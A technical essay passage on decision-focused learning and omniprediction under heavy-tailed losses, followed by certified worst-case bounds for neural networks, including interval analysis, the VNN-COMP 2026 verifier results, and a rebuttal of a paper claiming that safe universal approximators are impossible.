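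The SPO loss is hard to minimise because it jumps whenever the decision changes. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore train on SPO+, a convex function that is never smaller than the SPO loss. With two options, if the better option's true objective value is lower by Δ and the model predicts that it is lower by D, SPO+ is max(0, Δ − 2D). This is 0 when D is at least Δ/2. A mistake about a large true gap between the options adds more to SPO+ than a mistake about a small one.

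In experiments on shortest paths and portfolios, SPO+ helped most when the model was too simple for the data, and a linear model trained with SPO+ beat the much more flexible random forests. *Smart Predict–then–Optimize Paradigm for Portfolio Optimization in Real Markets* (2026) applies the approach to investment and mentions newer versions that guard against especially bad decisions.

Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that, with full knowledge of the distribution, minimising SPO+ also minimises the SPO loss if the costs have a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean. Rare disasters are not symmetric, and the insurance example shows what can go wrong. Let D be the amount by which the model predicts that going uninsured is cheaper. In a year without a disaster, going uninsured is cheaper by 60 euros and SPO+ is max(0, 60 − 2D). In a disaster year, insurance is cheaper by 999,940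 and SPO+ is max(0, 999,940 + 2D). The mean of SPO+ is

0.9999 · max(0, 60 − 2D) + 0.0001 · max(0, 999,940 + 2D),

which is smallest at D = 30. The model therefore recommends going uninsured, and the customer loses 40 euros a year on average, even with unlimited data. A model trained on squared error would learn the mean cost of 100 and recommend the insurance.

### One forecast for many decisions

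A public forecast serves many people with different payoffs, so nobody can train it for one decision. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) shows that exact outcome probabilities would suit everyone, but the amount of data needed to learn them generally grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Researchers have therefore looked for weaker properties that still protect every user.

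Calibration is the oldest of these criteria. A forecast is calibrated if, among all cases with the same prediction, the average outcome equals that prediction. Users whose payoffs are linear in the outcome can then act as if the forecast were true, and no other rule based only on the forecast gives them a higher average payoff.

A calibrated forecast can still lead to a large decision loss. Suppose 1% of houses stand on a flood plain and have a 1% chance of flooding each year, while the others never flood. A forecast of 0.01% for every house is calibrated. If a flood costs 1,000,000 euros and insurance costs 200, the expected flood cost under this forecast is 100, so nobody buys insurance. The true expected cost for owners on the flood plain is 10,000, so each loses 9,800 in expectation by not buying it.

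Omniprediction rules this out by adding a benchmark. An omnipredictor is a single forecast that lets every user with a payoff in a given class choose actions that do almost as well on average as the best rule in a benchmark set. If the set includes "insure only on the flood plain", the constant forecast fails. According to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025), the original result covered outcomes with two possible values and all convex losses.

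Calibration becomes difficult when the forecast has many components, because the number of possible predictions grows exponentially. Decision calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, requires only that predictions be correct on average among the cases in which a user takes the same action. Most of this work assumed losses that are linear in the outcome, which excludes, for example, an investor who minds one loss of 100 more than ten losses of 10.

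Two papers from 2025 extend the guarantees to non-linear losses. One of them, *Sample Efficient Omniprediction and Downstream Swap Regret for Non-Linear Losses* (Lu, Roth and Shi, 2025), uses approximation theory. It constructs a set of basis functions whose weighted sums come within δ of every loss in the class, uniformly over all outcomes. The forecaster predicts the means of these functions, and each user combines the predicted means using their own weights.

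For losses with a slope of at most L and d outcome variables, the number of basis functions needed is on the order of (L/δ)^d. With L = 1 and δ = 0.01, that is about 100 functions for one variable and 10¹⁰ for five. Some losses with more structure need far fewer. For example, a sum of p-th powers of the prediction errors can be represented exactly with only p·d functions.

Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* that if users always take the action with the lowest predicted loss, even checking decision calibration takes on the order of √m samples, where m is the number of basis functions. If users instead choose each action with probability proportional to e^(−β · predicted loss), the number of samples needed does not depend on m, which can even be infinite. With β = 10 and predicted losses of 0.2 and 0.3, such a user picks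 the action with the lower predicted loss 73% of the time. The smooth rule helps because a tiny change in the forecast can no longer flip the decision.

The table shows which payoffs each approach covers.

| Approach | Payoffs covered | Heavy-tailed losses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-calibrated inference, 2011 version | Positive utilities, because it uses the logarithm of expected utility | Not if losses are unlimited, since no added constant makes them all positive |
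| Decision-focused training with SPO+ | Linear in the unknown costs, with a bounded set of decisions | Only if costs are symmetric about their mean |
| Original decision calibration | Linear losses, finitely many outcomes | No |
| Tang and colleagues' version | Non-linear losses between 0 and 1, bounded outcomes | No |
| Original omniprediction | Convex losses, two possible outcomes | No |
| Lu and colleagues' version | Losses between 0 and 1 with limited slope, bounded outcomes | No |

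Work from October 2026 has not removed this limit. *Online Quantile Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2026) covers continuous outcomes, but only for bounded scoring rules at finitely many quantiles, and leaves unbounded losses such as the log loss as an open problem. *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026) studies forecasters who predict one case at a time, and includes an impossibility result for the class of all bounded proper losses (scoring rules that reward honest probabilities).

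These guarantees apply to large but bounded losses after rescaling, but may then require many more samples. Dividing every loss by a million brings the disaster of 1,000,000 euros into the range from 0 to 1. A guarantee to within 100 euros then requires an accuracy of 0.0001. The number of samples that Tang and colleagues need grows as the inverse fourth power of the accuracy, which gives 10¹⁶ samples, ignoring constants.

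One can cap an unbounded loss and treat the excess separately. If an insurer caps the Pareto claims at 100, a bounded-loss guarantee can cover the capped part, which accounts for 2.8 of the mean claim of 3. The remaining 0.2 depends on claims that rarely or never appear in the data, so the insurer has to estimate it from assumptions about the tail.

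## Can a worst-case error bound be built in or proved?

Testing a network on samples rarely establishes a uniform error bound, because the error can spike between samples. But a trained network is a formula with known weights, so one can calculate certified bounds from it. These are limits on the output that hold for every input in a region, including untested ones.

### Interval analysis

Suppose a frost heater should run at full power (1) when the temperature x is 0°C or lower, be off (0) at 1°C or higher, and run at power 1 − x in between. Two networks, each with two rectified linear units, compute this rule exactly:

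- Network A: 1 − max(0, x) + max(0, x − 1)
- Network B: max(0, 1 − max(0, x))

Interval analysis replaces every number in the calculation with a range. The table shows the ranges for temperatures from 0 to 2°C.

| Step | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First unit, max(0, x) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Input to the second unit | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Second unit | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Output | 1 − 2 + 0 = −1 to 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 | 0 to 1 |

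The true output ranges from 0 to 1, so the bounds are exact for network B and three times too wide for network A. A's output could reach 2 only if its first unit were 0, as it is at 0°C, and its second unit were 1, as it is at 2°C, at the same time. Interval analysis keeps only the range of each unit, so it cannot rule out this impossible combination. Its bounds can therefore be too wide, but they contain every possible output.

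Smaller input ranges give tighter bounds. Splitting the temperatures into 200 ranges of 0.01 degrees and analysing each separately narrows the bounds for network A to −0.01 and 1. With several inputs, the ranges form a box, and the number of small boxes needed to cover a region grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

The heating rule is an example function from *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019). The paper gives another pair of networks for it. For inputs from 0 to 1, the bounds are 0 to 1.5 for one network and 0 to 1 for the other.

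### Networks with nearly exact bounds

The classical approximation theorems guarantee that an accurate network exists, but not that interval analysis will give useful bounds on its output. Baader and colleagues proved that for any continuous function f on a compact set and any δ > 0, there is a rectified linear network for which interval analysis gives the minimum and maximum of f to within δ on every box in the set. If f ranges from 0.2 to 0.7 on a box and δ is 0.01, the calculated lower bound is between 0.19 and 0.21 and the upper bound is between 0.69 and 0.71. A box can be a single point, so the result includes the classical theorem.

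The proof cuts the graph of f into horizontal slices of height δ/2. For each slice, it builds a small network that outputs 0 where f is well below the slice and 1 where f is well above it, and never leaves the range from 0 to 1. Interval analysis is exact for every slice that lies clearly above or below all values of f on the box. At most two slices near the lowest value and two near the highest can cause errors, each of at most δ/2.

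In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020), Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues extended the theorem to most activation functions in use, including the sigmoid and tanh. Their proof needs an activation function that levels off on both sides, or one that can be used to build such a function. For example, max(0, x) can be used to build max(0, 1 − max(0, −x)), which levels off at 0 on the left and at 1 on the right. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves a version for the rounded arithmetic that computers use.

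Both earlier proofs show how to build the network, but it can be enormous. Suppose f has five inputs between 0 and 1, δ is 0.1, and f never changes by more than the largest change in any single input. The proof by Baader and colleagues then uses a grid with 20 steps per axis, which contains about 400 billion boxes of various sizes. Each slice can need a separate bump function for nearly every box. Wang and colleagues count 47 rectified linear units in each such bump, which their own construction reduces to 22.

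Much smaller networks may exist for a particular function, but no efficient method can find them in general unless P = NP. Wang and colleagues show this by considering networks whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. Estimating the lowest and highest outputs of such a network to within any tolerance smaller than 1/2 is NP-hard. A tolerance of 1/2 is trivial, because 1/2 is then always a valid estimate for both.

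The proof translates a logical formula into a network. If some assignment of true and false makes the formula true, the network's output exceeds 1/2 + δ at some input; otherwise it never exceeds 1/2 − δ. Even a rough estimate of the highest output would therefore show whether the formula can be true, and deciding this is NP-hard. If one could quickly turn any accurate network into one with nearly exact interval bounds, interval analysis of the new network would give this estimate.

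In practice, developers train networks to have tight bounds, with mixed success. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories. Certified accuracy is the share of test photos that the network provably classifies correctly under any change to the pixels up to a stated size. The 2019 figures are the best that Baader and colleagues could cite, and the 2026 figures come from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

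| Largest change to each pixel value, as a share of its range | Year | Accuracy on unchanged photos | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 2019 | 49.5% | 32.0% |
| 8/255 | 2026 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| 2/255 | 2026 | 83.5% | 66.0% |

Ordinary networks already classified more than 95% of the unchanged photos correctly in 2019. The theorem shows that interval analysis itself does not make this gap unavoidable. The networks may be too small, training may fail to find the right weights, or the photos may not contain enough information for a classifier to be both accurate and robust.

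### Exact verification

More computation can give exact bounds even for a network that wasn't trained for this purpose. In network A, the second unit switches on at 1°C. Below that, the output is 1 − x, which lies between 0 and 1. Above it, the output is 1 − x + (x − 1) = 0. Checking the two cases separately gives the exact range, 0 to 1.

A network with 300 rectified linear units has up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of units that are on and off. Verifiers avoid checking them all with a method called branch and bound:

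1. Calculate bounds on the output for the whole region.
2. If the bounds prove the property, stop.
3. Otherwise, split the region in two, or treat the on and off states of one unit as separate cases, and repeat the process for each part.

Most verifiers also search for a counterexample, which is an input that violates the property.

Mixed-integer optimisation states the same problem as a set of linear constraints with some yes-or-no variables. Suppose the input z of a unit lies between −M and M. Then y = max(0, z) is equivalent to the four constraints

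y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ M·b, y ≤ z + M·(1 − b),

where b is 0 if the unit is off and 1 if it is on. A solver then looks for the input with the highest output that satisfies the constraints for every unit.

What one can prove depends on what one can compare the network with:

| Claim | Comparison | Can a verifier prove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The heater's power is always between 0 and 1 | A stated limit | Yes |
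| The network is within 0.01 of 1 − x between 0 and 1°C | A known formula | Yes |
| The flood-damage formula is within 0.2 million euros of the true damage | An unknown function | No |

To check the second claim, one combines the network and the formula into a larger network that outputs their difference, and then bounds that output. If the formula gives the true payoffs, the proved bound is a valid ε and the decision loss is at most 2ε. One of the competition's benchmarks uses the same approach to check whether a network that steers a taxiing aircraft stays within a stated distance of a simpler piecewise-linear model.

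For the third claim, a verifier can prove that the formula never predicts more than 20 million euros of damage, but it cannot prove that a flood never causes more. Someone who knows a limit on how steeply the true damage can rise could use closely spaced measurements to bound that damage, but the number of measurements needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

### How far verification reaches in 2026

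An annual competition compares verifiers on the same tasks and on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 regular sets of tests in 2025. By 2026, the competition had grown to 13 tools and 24 regular sets. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for an incorrect answer.

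The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 regular properties, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to the other 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the image tasks.

| Task | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier for small images in 200 categories | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
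| Small vision transformers | About 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign networks with mostly binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the transformers, but the transformers' operations are harder to bound, and some of the VGG-16 properties allow only a single pixel to change. The 94% success rate (3,164 of 3,373) does not apply to networks in general, because the organisers and participants choose the tasks. Some tasks leave out the easiest properties, while others use very small regions, such as camera movements of a hundredth of a millimetre.

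Verifiers can also be wrong. The tool NeuralSAT gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 properties of the vision transformers. This set contains almost no violated properties, so the scoring could not detect a faulty proof.

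Computer rounding is another problem, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic. In 50 tests involving adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 violations, while two other tools each reported 17 violations. At least one property therefore had both a claimed proof and a claimed counterexample. None of the three tools lost points, probably because the rules accept counterexamples that miss the limit by up to 0.0001. Users can avoid such cases by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need.

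### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design looks up advice in a large precomputed table, and researchers trained 45 small networks to replace the table. Each network has 300 rectified linear units in six layers and takes five inputs, such as the distance to another aircraft. It scores five possible instructions, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

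Researchers wrote ten properties that the networks should satisfy. One forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four apply to all 45 networks and six apply to one network each, which makes 186 checks. The first attempts took between seconds and days per check, and some never finished. In 2026, with a time limit of 116 seconds, three tools completed all 186 checks, proving that the property held in 139 and finding violations in 47.

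Each violation comes with a specific input, so the developers can retrain the network or keep the original table for inputs near it. But ten properties cover only some situations, and a network that satisfies them all can still differ from the table elsewhere. Because the table is known, the developers could also bound the network's difference from it directly. Even that bound would not prove that a whole encounter ends safely, because the outcome depends on a sequence of instructions and on how both aircraft respond.

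### Power grids

Grid operators must regularly find the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without overloading any equipment, a problem called optimal power flow. A neural network can predict the solution quickly, but its prediction may violate a physical limit.

In the competition's version of the problem, one part of the network predicts the settings from the demand at each location, and the other calculates how much these settings violate the limits on power balance, line flows, generator output and voltage. The verifier has to prove that the violation stays within a tolerance for every pattern of demand close to a given one. Because the equations of the grid are known, this turns a question about a physical system into one about the network's output.

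These tests use only demand ranges and tolerances for which a simple gradient search found no violation. α,β-CROWN proved 62 of the 69 properties, left one undecided and found violations of the other six, all of which the simple search had missed.

In 2020 Andreas Venzke and colleagues used mixed-integer optimisation to calculate the worst violation itself for a linear version of the problem. They also calculated a worst-case decision loss, the largest extra cost of the predicted settings over the best ones. The worst cases were up to ten times as bad as those found by sampling and occurred at the edge of the training region. Training the network on a larger region than it would operate in reduced them.

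### Controllers that tolerate an error

An engineer can also choose the permitted error first and design the system around it. The drone in the earlier example faces gusts of up to 0.1 metres. If it must stay within 0.15 metres of its course, each correction can be off by up to 0.05 metres. The ideal correction is known to be −1.1x, so a verifier can check that the network's output is within 0.05 metres of it for every deviation x of up to 0.15 metres.

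In 2018 Michael Hertneck and colleagues applied this idea to model predictive control, in which a controller plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at every step. They designed a controller that remains safe if each action is wrong by up to a fixed amount. They then trained a network to imitate it and tested the network from random starting states. The tests give a statistical guarantee that, with high confidence, the network stays within the permitted error from most starting states, though it can still fail from a rare one.

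Verifiers can cover every state in a region if the whole system is simple enough to write as a network. One set of tests in the 2026 competition concerns a controller for a drone that moves in two dimensions. The proof of stability uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that falls at every step as the system approaches equilibrium. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each decided all 80 properties, proving 68 and finding violations of the other 12. No other tool decided more than nine.

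In these tests, the model of the drone's motion is itself a small network that approximates the physics, so the proofs apply to the modeled drone. To extend them to a real drone, the engineer would also have to bound the model's error and design a controller that tolerates it.

### Are catastrophic failures inevitable?

In the unreviewed paper *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators*, Yao (2025) argues that no useful network can be safe. The main argument is that almost every smooth function has "catastrophes", or abrupt changes, densely packed among its inputs. Since universal approximators can approximate all these functions, Yao concludes that every useful approximator must have dense catastrophes too.

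The conclusion does not follow, even if the premises are true. Universal approximation is a property of a whole family of functions, so it does not show that any particular member fails. Polynomials can approximate functions that oscillate, but x² does not oscillate. Network B also belongs to a universal family, and interval analysis proves that its output stays between 0 and 1.

Yao also argues that a randomly chosen large network almost certainly has dense catastrophes, because large networks can approximate any smooth function. This doesn't follow, because being able to get close to every function doesn't determine how likely a property is. For example, fractions come arbitrarily close to every number between 0 and 1, but a number drawn uniformly from that range has probability 0 of being a fraction. Even if the claim were true, it might not apply to trained networks, because training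 does not choose networks at random.

The premise about smooth functions is based on a misreading of a theorem by the mathematician Hassler Whitney, none of whose work appears in the paper's references. Whitney's 1955 theorem shows that, for most smooth maps from the plane to the plane (in a precise sense of "most"), the only singularities are folds, which lie along curves, and cusps, which are isolated points. Curves and isolated points cover no area, so the singularities are not dense. The output also doesn't change abruptly at them. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x², y) has a fold along the line x = 0, where moving x by 0.01 changes the first output by only 0.0001.

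Yao treats every kink in a rectified linear network as a catastrophe, although only the slope changes at a kink and the output does not jump. Network B, for example, has kinks at 0 and 1°C, but changing its input by 0.01°C never changes its output by more than 0.01. Yao calculates that over 40% of inputs to a small network with 100 units are "catastrophically unstable". This figure estimates the share of inputs that lie near a kink, not how much the output changes there.

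The paper's formula for large networks also gives impossible results. For two inputs and C units, it gives the share of inputs within a distance δ of a kink as 1 − e^(−0.347·C/δ) or more. With one unit and δ = 0.001, this is practically 100%, but the true share in a unit square is less than 0.3%, because a single unit's kink lies along one straight line. Yao derives a maximum safe size of about 0.000028 units from this formula, so even a network with one unit would be far too large.

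The robust approximation theorems contradict the conclusion. Suppose a useful function changes by at most 0.1 within a small box of inputs. With δ = 0.01, there is a single network whose certified bounds are at most 0.12 apart on that box and similarly tight on every other box. The network is accurate everywhere and has no large, abrupt changes that the function lacks.

The adversarial examples Yao cites do not support the further argument that real tasks themselves require unstable functions. For example, a network may misclassify a photo after changes too small for people to notice. If people see no difference, the correct answer has not changed, so the instability is in the trained network, not the task. Yao also claims that adversarial examples exist for "virtually any input", but for the CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 66%, a verifier has proved that two thirds of the test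 photos have none within 2/255.

On photos, networks with certified bounds are still less accurate than ordinary ones, and it is unclear how much of this gap better training can remove. If the correct answer changes abruptly between nearby inputs, the user still needs a safety margin around that change.
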